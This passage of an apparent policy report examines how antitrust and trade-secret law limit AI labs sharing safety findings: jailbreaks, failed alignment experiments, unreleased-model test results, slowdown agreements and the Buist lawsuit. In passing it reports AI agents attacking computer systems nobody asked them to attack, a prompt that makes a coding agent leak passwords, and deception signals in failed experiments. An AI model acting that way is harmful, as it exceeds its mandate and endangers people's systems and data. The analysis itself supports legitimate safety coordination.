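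Both agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which contained two further safety zones. As Felstead explains, one covered collaborations whose members had a combined market share of 20% or less. The other covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

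Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the leading AI labs. That is probably right for the Forum's members, since few comparable developers remain outside it. Two labs working only with each other might have had a better case under the research zone, because they could have pointed to Google, Meta and others as independent competitors.

*AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, an analysis from the US think tank American Action Forum, quotes the agencies' reasons for withdrawing the guidelines in 2024. The agencies considered the guidelines outdated and thought they failed to address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms. They offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became the commission's chair, dissented from the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked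 the public what new guidance should contain.

The withdrawal did not affect a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. That statement focuses mainly on technical details such as threat signatures and attackers' internet addresses. The institute, which favours free markets, argues that it does not adequately cover jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other flaws in AI models.

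### European law

A lab that does business in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, wherever it is based. The article prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examine how the article would apply to 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies. They explain that an exchange can be unlawful if it reduces competitors' uncertainty about what the others will do in the market. Their list of sensitive information includes research programmes and their results, as well as prices, costs and product plans. A lab's unpublished safety experiments could therefore count as sensitive even if they reveal nothing about prices.

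The European factors resemble the American ones. Data are safer to share if they are old, public or combined with other companies' data. The European Commission generally regards information as historic after a year, but Hua and Belfield expect AI research to age faster. Faster aging would help a lab that wants to share the log of a failed experiment from an earlier generation of models.

Some restrictive agreements can still qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3). The companies must show that their cooperation improves products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is necessary to achieve it, and that enough competition remains. In 1994 the Commission counted an expected improvement in driver safety among the benefits of a joint venture for a new type of car glass. Companies can therefore cite safety benefits when seeking an exemption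 under European law, but they still need convincing evidence.

Hua and Belfield see the necessity requirement as a major obstacle for AI labs. If an independent research institute could check a lab's safety work, the lab would struggle to show that a competitor needed to do it. An intermediary that merely passes confidential information between competitors offers no protection, and the EU's courts have held a consulting firm liable for helping to run a cartel. A later section covers intermediaries and clean teams, the small walled-off groups that can review rivals' information.

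Hua and Belfield are most concerned about a "heads-up", in which a lab tells competitors about research or a product before release so that they can raise safety objections. This reveals the lab's plans and gives the companies a chance to agree on a delay. Hua and Belfield rate it as riskier than sharing reports of past incidents, and suggest sending the material to an independent standards body instead.

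They also warn against shutting out competitors. If membership of a safety body became important for doing business, its admission rules would have to be objective and apply equally to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum could face this question if exchanging information privately gave its members a substantial advantage over smaller developers.

In 2023, the Commission replaced the guidelines that Hua and Belfield relied on. The new horizontal guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, have a longer chapter on exchanging information. Under them, a product's future characteristics are sensitive if they matter to consumers, and a single disclosure can be enough to break the law, even if only one company shares information. A company that receives a rival's plans and does not object may have to prove that it ignored them. If one lab's safety team emailed another's about the capabilities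 of an unreleased model, both labs would have a legal problem.

A more recent case shows how the Commission separates technical cooperation from collusion. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. Engineers from the companies had met regularly to discuss the technology. The Commission accepted some of that work, but objected to the companies' agreement on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid and to their understanding that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. AI labs could compare safety methods without doing anything similar, but they would run the same risk if they agreed that no one needed to exceed a minimum standard.

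### The verdict on each sample item

No court has ruled on an exchange of safety findings between AI labs, so these assessments apply principles from other industries. They assume that two leading labs share each item privately.

| Item | What a rival could learn about future competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on current models | Very little | Low |
| A test result on an unreleased model | That a new model is coming and what it can do | Moderate, falling after release |
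| The record of a failed alignment method | Which research the lab has tried and perhaps dropped | Fairly low |
| A training codebase | Costs, efficiency and technical plans | High |
| A planned release date | When the lab will launch its next product | High |

Jailbreaks are the easiest safety findings to share under antitrust law. A lab needs current, specific details of a jailbreak to fix its model. Sharing such details would be suspicious if they concerned prices, but a jailbreak does not help anyone set a price or plan a launch. Sharing it also helps the recipient improve its product. The antitrust risk would grow only if the labs attached a condition, such as a promise that neither would advertise its stronger safeguards.

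A test result on an unreleased model can reveal both a danger and the developer's product plans. If lab A reports that its next model can plan a cyberattack without human help, lab B learns about the danger and also that A has a more capable model coming. Felstead notes that access to unreleased models could let a competitor infer commercially sensitive information. Lab A could leave out the model's name, general test scores and expected launch date, or wait until release to share the result. Waiting would do little harm for a routine result but could defeat the purpose of an urgent warning.

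Several factors favour sharing the failed method. The experiment is over, the record need not contain prices, and the exchange saves a competitor from repeating wasted work, a benefit courts can recognise. Other factors weigh against sharing: the record is detailed and confidential, and it may reveal the direction of A's research. The labs could reduce these problems by waiting several months and removing the cost of computing time and any mention of planned products. The record would still include the model size, the training method and the signs of hidden deception, which B's assistant needs.

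The labs would take a greater risk if they also agreed on what to do next. Testing different methods improves their joint chance of success, as an earlier section showed. But if lab A promised to work only on one method and lab B only on another, this could look like an agreement to divide a market, especially if the methods lead to commercial products. The risk is lower if each lab reads the evidence and chooses its projects independently. Labs can reconcile their priors just by exchanging evidence, so doing this fits the law better than joint planning would.

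Sharing a training codebase is much harder to defend. The code may reveal how efficiently a lab uses its computers, what each training run costs and which products it is preparing. If two leading labs gave each other their complete code, they would end much of the competition between their research teams. A lab could avoid these problems by publishing its code, but it would lose a valuable trade secret. Short extracts, such as the part that measures deception, would be much safer to share, though less useful to an assistant trying to learn a lab's tacit judgement.

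Labs have the least justification for sharing release dates, which are specific, concern the future, and could help a rival decide when to launch or whether to hurry. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of information that could soften competition. Safety teams coordinating the repair of a shared flaw can usually agree on a repair date without discussing the next model. If the labs agreed to delay a launch, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

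Antitrust law would still apply if the labs fed the records to an AI model. According to the American Action Forum, the Justice Department claimed in litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents, that landlords had supplied confidential data on actual rents and occupancy to train a common pricing model. An AI research assistant trained on two labs' records would raise a similar concern if those records included costs or launch plans. The comparison would be weaker if they contained only the results of safety experiments, because the assistant would not be setting anyone's prices. The labs would still have to clean the records before training.

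### Real risk or fear of risk

Felstead argues that courts would probably uphold joint testing and incident sharing under the rule of reason, but that labs can't be sure of this in advance. An investigation would cost them money and damage their reputations even if they won, so cautious companies may decide not to cooperate. The loss of the old guidelines strengthens this argument.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that antitrust experts have questioned even Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. If a defensive project like this raises legal doubts, a lab's lawyers can easily find reasons to advise against a more ambitious exchange.

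The opposing view is that genuine safety exchange is already lawful and the labs know it. The American Action Forum expects little concern about sharing non-economic data, which would include most experiment results. Chris Lehane's remarks indicated that OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025, and no US enforcement agency appears to have challenged them. Felstead himself observes that agencies do not open an investigation merely because competitors work together, since investigations take so many resources. On this view, the labs may be using antitrust law as a convenient explanation for secrecy that has commercial causes.

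The two views disagree more about how labs behave than about the law, and the answer probably differs from item to item. Suppose a lab's lawyers see a 1% chance that an exchange will lead to a legal dispute costing $20 million, which is an expected cost of $200,000. The lab might accept that for jailbreaks, since it gets its rivals' jailbreaks in return. The same small risk could stop it from sharing the record of a failed method, because sharing that record brings it little benefit.

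## Proposed antitrust exemptions and the 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

When a lab expects little benefit from sharing a failed method, even modest legal protection might change its decision. US law already offers some protection, and in 2026 the labs and their critics began arguing about whether labs need more. Most of that argument has been about whether labs may agree to slow AI development. Antitrust law treats such an agreement much more harshly than an exchange of research results.

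### Forms of protection

Before starting a project, a company can describe it to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department publishes these letters, so other companies can learn from them. In 2000 it wrote one to the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry that wanted to help energy companies exchange information about cyberattacks and good security practices. The department had no objection as long as the companies did not exchange prices or similar information. On this precedent, a letter could cover methods for making AI models safer as well as threats to them, and two labs could ask for one on sharing records of failed alignment methods.

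A favourable letter leaves some risk because the department can change its position, and the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can still sue. No letter on exchanging AI safety findings appears to be public.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 is a closer fit for research. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason under federal law and similar state laws. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins a case over the notified conduct can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. If a court found that an exchange had cost customers $10 million, notification would reduce the labs' damages from $30 million to $10 million, but it would not reduce the cost of defending the case.

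The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments and the exchange and analysis of research information, so it can cover alignment methods and negative results. But partners lose its protection if they exchange prices, costs or marketing information that the venture does not reasonably need, or if they restrict each other's research outside the venture. With narrow exceptions, they also lose it for agreements that require a member to share inventions or developments from outside the venture. A requirement to share old experiment logs could fall under this last exclusion, depending on whether a failed method counts as a development. The labs could reduce this uncertainty by letting each member choose what to contribute, or by repeating the most important experiments together.

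The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some exchanges between private companies from antitrust law. Companies may share cyber threat indicators, such as descriptions of software vulnerabilities or of ways to defeat security controls, and defensive measures against such threats. They must do so for cybersecurity purposes, and the exemption does not cover price fixing or exchanges of future competitive plans.

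The 2015 Act protects computer systems, so it covers only part of what labs know about safety. A prompt that makes a coding agent leak a customer's passwords would probably qualify. A court might exclude a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, because it threatens people more than computers. The Act also excludes conduct that merely violates a consumer service's terms, which could rule out some cases of distillation. The record of a failed alignment method would almost never qualify.

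The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent channel. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it that November and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Exchanges made while the Act was in force keep their protection, but a lab planning a new exchange would first have to check whether Congress had renewed the Act again.

Congress could pass a new antitrust exemption for AI. The Law Reform Institute drafted one for AI model risks in 2025. Like the Frontier Model Forum's three categories, an exemption defined by risk might leave out negative results that reveal no danger, unless its drafters also listed safety methods and test results.

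| Protection | What it does | Would it cover the record of a failed method? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | States whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a plan | Yes, if the labs included it in the request and the department agreed |
| Notification under the 1993 Act | Limits damages to the actual loss; the Act also guarantees the rule of reason | Probably, as part of a joint research venture |
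| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempts exchanges about cyber threats and defences while the Act is in force | Almost never |
| A new exemption for AI model risks | Would exempt whatever Congress defined as a risk | The danger it revealed, but perhaps not the whole record |

None of these protections applies to European law, and none prevents a lawsuit over trade secrets.

### The agencies' inquiry

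New guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker to obtain than a new law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC opened their inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and that several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work among AI labs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute submitted its comments about jailbreaks and poisoned training data to the same inquiry.

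The agencies do not appear to have published draft or final guidance since then. New guidance would help most if it dealt with specific cases, such as by stating that two labs may exchange records of finished safety experiments after removing costs and product plans. Courts would not have to follow it, and a later administration could withdraw it, as the agencies did with the earlier guidelines. But a lab's lawyers could cite it when advising on an exchange, and they might worry less about a federal investigation.

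### How slowing development became the main issue

By the summer of 2026, some labs were openly discussing a coordinated slowdown, which carries much greater legal risk than sharing safety findings. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, Anthropic's policy research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead points out that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, which is ordinarily illegal per se.

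The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until everyone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, and a high risk if the labs commit to stopping together. A third version, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, carries a risk between the two, because one lab's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products.

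A pause works better if the labs commit to it in writing, check on each other and penalise anyone who breaks the agreement. But Felstead notes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Anthropic's chief executive brought the question to a much larger audience on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

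Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate. Amodei recognised that some forms of the second step would be "legally challenging". According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he suggested that the US government could mediate talks between labs, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

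The second step combines two activities that antitrust law treats differently. Labs would have to compare evidence about which tests work to write a safety standard, and courts would probably judge that comparison under the rule of reason. A limit on the rate of progress would affect when customers got better models. A waiver for "safety conversations" could cover only the work on standards or both activities, depending on its wording.

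The other companies responded the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI described this as safety work, and what the three companies told each other is not public.

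President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His administration was reportedly also hostile to AI companies' request for legal protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the leading labs of wanting to use safety to keep others out.

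A broad exemption goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The companies may have asked for different things, or asked for more in private than in public. Either way, the administration was responding to a plan to slow down together, so the remark doesn't show how the Justice Department would treat a request to exchange records of failed experiments.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

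The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other executives accepted it in their replies. Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

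The companies would probably argue first that they never made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that make an agreement plausible, and held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The executives endorsed a goal, but their public statements set no maximum rate of progress, no dates and no penalty for a company that went faster. However, the Supreme Court found an agreement among the cardboard box makers without any written terms. The contacts Lehane confirmed could also give a judge a reason to let the case continue.

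The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If development sped up after the alleged agreement, subscribers would struggle to prove that they had received worse products, although they could argue that development would have been faster still without the agreement.

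Whatever happens in this case, the labs can jointly ask Congress for an antitrust exemption or a legal limit on the pace of AI development. The Supreme Court established in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. This doctrine would not protect a private agreement to slow down while Congress considered the request.

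No ruling or settlement in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation and on steps that Anthropic takes by itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements, including testing requirements and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. It describes the company's own measures as voluntary and unilateral. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that one of these measures is a delay in training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

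Both approaches reduce the antitrust problem, because a unilateral delay involves no agreement and, as Felstead observes, companies obeying a law are plainly not conspiring. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei still opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

Even a unilateral announcement carries some legal risk if a company seems to be inviting its rivals to follow. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive described on an investor call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. The FTC did not have to show that the competitor had accepted. A lab takes less risk if it explains what it is doing and why, without offering to continue only if others join.

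### The lawsuit and the exchange of findings

The *Buist* plaintiffs object to an agreement about the speed of AI development, and labs can exchange safety evidence without one. When lab A tells lab B that a method failed, B saves a month of computing time and can develop its next model at least as fast as before. Even if the plaintiffs won on every point, courts would still judge the exchange under the rule of reason.

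In practice, it is harder to separate sharing safety findings from agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs support their claim with several weeks of contacts between the labs' staff, which OpenAI had described as safety work. If labs had also been exchanging test results on unreleased models, a plaintiff could argue that each was using the results to check that the others were slowing down. Alaga and Schuett's scheme connects the two directly, because a failed test leads to a warning, and the warning leads to a pause.

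Of the five sample items, a planned release date would be the most damaging in such a case, and a test result on an unreleased model could also be damaging. A jailbreak or an old record of a failed method would be much less useful to a plaintiff, because neither shows how quickly a lab intends to move. The items that best reconcile research priors are therefore not the ones that the dispute over pace makes riskiest to share.

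The lawsuit could still discourage labs from sharing safety findings. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand relevant messages between the companies, and a court can order a lab to hand over confidential material while keeping it from the public. A lab's lawyers might therefore tell its safety researchers to stop writing to counterparts at other labs until the case is over. That would affect informal exchanges most, because nobody has recorded their purpose or which subjects are off limits.

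Labs could protect an exchange of findings by keeping it separate from any discussion of the pace of development. They could put it in its own written agreement, notify the agencies under the 1993 Act, and send researchers who have no say over launch dates. Each lab would then decide independently what to do with the evidence. This would work well for records of completed experiments but would be harder for urgent warnings, because a lab that learns of a serious danger in a rival's new model may have to reconsider its own launch, and a plaintiff could present that decision as part of an agreement.

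### Exemption or guidance

Felstead makes the fullest case for clearer legal protection. He thinks the fear of lawsuits deters even lawful safety work. Federal guidance would only partly remove that fear, because it does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety work, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, which he thinks antitrust enforcers are right to watch closely.

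In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) reject the premise that the labs need an exemption. They call the request "a ruse" and support structured safety talks instead. The carmakers' pollution case gives their suspicion some support, because the government accused those companies of using technical cooperation to delay a costly improvement. An exemption for a slowdown could also protect the leading companies, since a limit on progress makes it harder for others to catch up.

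In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Some suggested business review letters or similar opinions from the FTC, and one urged the agencies to answer requests promptly.

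Their reasons varied. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another thought a standards organisation could do the work within existing law, and a third wanted the government to regulate AI directly instead of relying on the labs. Some doubted that Congress could write a good exemption, since a law is harder to update than guidance if the technology changes. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

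The Chamber gave no count of the answers and published only selected passages, so the poll is a rough guide to expert opinion. The Chamber also asked only about slowing or coordinating releases. Experts who think existing law is adequate for that would presumably be even more comfortable with labs exchanging experiment logs. One respondent worried that agencies would have to weigh lost competition against improved safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Exchanging findings need not raise that problem, because a lab can defend it on the ordinary ground that it improves both companies' products.

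Some lawyers in private practice also think the debate has exaggerated the obstacles. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

The case for a new exemption for exchanging findings looks weak. The 1993 Act already covers joint research, a business review letter can address a particular plan, and the antitrust risk of sharing a jailbreak or an old negative result is already fairly low. An exemption broad enough to remove all doubt might also cover the sharing of training code and launch plans, which poses a real danger to competition. A narrow exemption would have to define safety research, and projects such as scalable oversight would be difficult to classify.

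Neither a letter nor a notification would stop a private plaintiff from arguing that an agreement to slow AI development was illegal per se. Labs that want a binding agreement to slow down probably do need Congress to require the slowdown or permit it.

Asking the Justice Department for a business review letter would also help show how much of the labs' secrecy is due to antitrust law. Two labs could propose a small exchange, perhaps of 20 records of failed alignment experiments, each at least six months old, with costs and product plans removed. If the department objected, the labs' caution would look justified. If it approved and they still shared nothing, the remaining explanations would be the records' commercial value, the effort of writing them up, and the labs' duties of confidentiality.

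## Trade secrets, contracts and other limits of confidentiality

Even if the Justice Department approved an exchange of failed alignment experiments, each lab would have to decide whether to risk letting a competitor read its records. Trade secret law reduces that risk by letting a lab show a record to one rival without making it free for everyone to use. But it also exposes the rival to a later accusation that it misused what it read, which is harder to answer when an AI research assistant did the reading.

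### The elements of a trade secret

In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen trade secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under state law. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that 48 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The federal act and the model law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, and the log of a failed alignment experiment would have to meet each part of that definition to qualify.

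The log must be the right kind of information, but this requirement is easy to meet. The federal definition of a trade secret, published on GovInfo, covers all types of scientific, technical and business information, including methods and code, however the owner stores it. Beck Reed Riden points out that neither law requires a human author, so a log written by an AI agent can qualify.

The log must also be secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, defines information as secret if people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering (taking apart a product to see how it works).

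AI agents may make this requirement harder to meet. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method in half an hour, and a result that any lab's agents could reproduce so quickly is arguably easy to work out. A failure that appeared only on the largest models after weeks of training would still be secret. The owner may also have to prove that a finding is not easy to work out. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reported in July 2026 that an appeals court had ordered a new trial because the jury instructions wrongly required the defendant to prove that the secrets could be lawfully discovered.

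The log must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret. A lab could point to the month of computing time that a rival without the log would spend on the same experiment. Finally, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the log secret, such as limiting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 likewise requires secrecy, commercial value and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It also covers goods whose design or production "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A court might treat a model trained on a rival's stolen records as such a product, although the directive's drafters were thinking of ordinary manufacturing.

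### What disclosure does to a secret

A lab that publishes its log permanently loses any trade secrets in it, and sharing the log with even one rival can have the same effect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026), which Beck Reed Riden describes, a woman without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had taken trade secrets she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. A federal judge dismissed the claim because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's answers, but the judge held that owning information does not make it secret.

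The owner of a trade secret can share it selectively without losing legal protection. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a company had modified furnaces for recycling scrap metal and told two other firms about the changes in the hope of doing business with them. A federal appeals court held that these limited disclosures did not destroy the secret, because an owner who could tell nobody would struggle to profit from it.

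Two labs would be unwise to rely on that ruling without a contract. A confidentiality agreement binds the recipient and is good evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It should also specify what happens when it ends. If lab B's duty of secrecy expired after three years, B might be free to publish lab A's log, and A might struggle to argue that the log was still secret.

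### Negative results as trade secrets

Records of failed methods do the most to bring two assistants' priors into agreement, and trade secret law can protect them as fully as records of successes. In their official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the commissioners gave the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which could be very valuable to a competitor. An earlier definition of a trade secret covered only information in continuous use in a business, which would have excluded most failures.

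The furnace case supports the same view. The defendants tried to separate knowing what to do from knowing what to avoid. The court was not persuaded, because someone who learns what to avoid often also learns what to do.

Some lawyers doubt that knowledge of failures should get trade secret protection. Charles Tait Graves argued in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007) that it puts departing employees in an absurd position. An engineer who knows that a design fails can't reasonably be expected to build it again at a new company just to show that they aren't using their former employer's secret. The objection applies less to an exchange between labs, because they can agree in advance on what the recipient may do with the information. But a promise not to "use" a negative result would still be odd, since the normal way to use one is to avoid the approach that failed.

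### The recipient's risk

Companies can be liable for secrets they did not steal. Issues in Internet Law's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* sets out the uniform act's definition of misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret with reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, such as breaking a duty of secrecy. A researcher at lab B could therefore create a problem for B by hearing about a rival's failed experiment from an indiscreet friend who works there. A formal exchange removes this problem, but B faces a different one if it uses the shared record for a purpose the agreement does not allow.

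Under federal law, a court can order a company to stop using a trade secret and to pay for the owner's loss and its own unjust gains. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. A lab might also fear being ordered to delete a model built using the secret. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. That was a consumer protection case, but a judge in a trade secret case could consider a similar order.

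To win a trade secret case, the owner usually has to show that the other company acquired, disclosed or used the secret. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* why this is hard to prove with AI. Courts often infer use from what they can see. In a 2015 case against a maker of design software, the defendant's programs allegedly had the same bugs as the plaintiff's. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a start-up showed off advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after its founder's colleague had left WeRide, and an expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. But AI labs release new abilities so often that outsiders can rarely tell a copied advance from an independent one.

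Using a negative result leaves even less evidence. If lab B never runs an experiment, its products contain no copied code or telltale bug. Neither lab can easily prove whether B skipped the experiment because of lab A's log or would have skipped it anyway. This protects B in court to some extent, but it also makes A less willing to share, because A can't tell whether B is keeping to the agreement.

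Lab B could save a copy of its AI assistant before giving it A's records, which it couldn't do with a human researcher. If A later complained, B could defend itself by asking the saved copy for advice on the same experiment. If that copy also advised against the experiment, its advice would be evidence that A's records made no difference. The evidence would be imperfect, because models' answers shift with small changes in wording.

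### What a trained model keeps

Copyright research gives some idea of how much text a model can retain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. When given summaries of books that were not part of this extra training, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, including single word-for-word passages of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

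Before the extra training, GPT-4o had reproduced almost no long passages. Safety training had taught the models not to recite books, but the text was still in their weights. Training on machine-written stories brought out far less of that text, so Liu and colleagues concluded that training on familiar text had led the models to reproduce what they had memorised earlier.

A model would probably memorize less of a lab's experiment logs than of a popular novel, because the novel may appear in its training data many times and a private log perhaps only once. The highest figures are also not typical. In the tests across authors, the models reproduced about 49% of a book on average, and about three quarters of that was in runs of only five to nine words. A codebase is a greater risk than a log because developers repeat the same code in many files.

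Removing knowledge from a model after training is unreliable. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model personal details about 400 fictitious people, then applied five published methods for making it forget some of them. After one method, the model produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes it was meant to forget, because the method had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the model's ranking without erasing them.

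*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a small model. Removal methods that had scored well on ordinary questions still let facts leak in 72.8–84.3% of adversarial attempts, compared with 87.5% without any removal. The researchers agreed with seven of the ten automatic judgements they checked by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Neither experiment tested a research prior, such as an expectation that a family of methods will fail. An auditor can check for a postcode because it is a single fact, but a research prior is spread over many answers. Hu and colleagues also point out that removing one piece of general knowledge often disturbs related knowledge. A lab would therefore find it harder to remove a research prior than a postcode, and harder to show that it had done so.

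Lab B could avoid the problem by giving the model the records only when it is used, or by training a small add-on to the model and deleting it when the agreement ended. Neither method would undo the assistant's influence on earlier work. If the assistant had advised on 200 experiments, Lab B's logs would reflect Lab A's evidence, and Lab B's next model might train on those logs.

### Clauses written for people

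Confidentiality agreements usually limit what the recipient may do with the information, as the Forum's covered uses do. Many also require the recipient to return or destroy the information when the agreement ends. Some technology companies add a residual-knowledge clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember unaided, provided they did not memorise it on purpose. With this clause, companies do not have to police what their engineers remember.

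These clauses assume human readers, and each works differently for an assistant.

| Clause | Human researcher | Assistant that searches documents | Assistant trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Reads for the agreed purpose and tries to keep the knowledge out of other work | The lab can limit access to approved projects | The knowledge may affect any task |
| Residual knowledge | May use what stays in unaided memory | Probably no help, since the assistant looks the text up | Unclear, since the usual wording refers to people |
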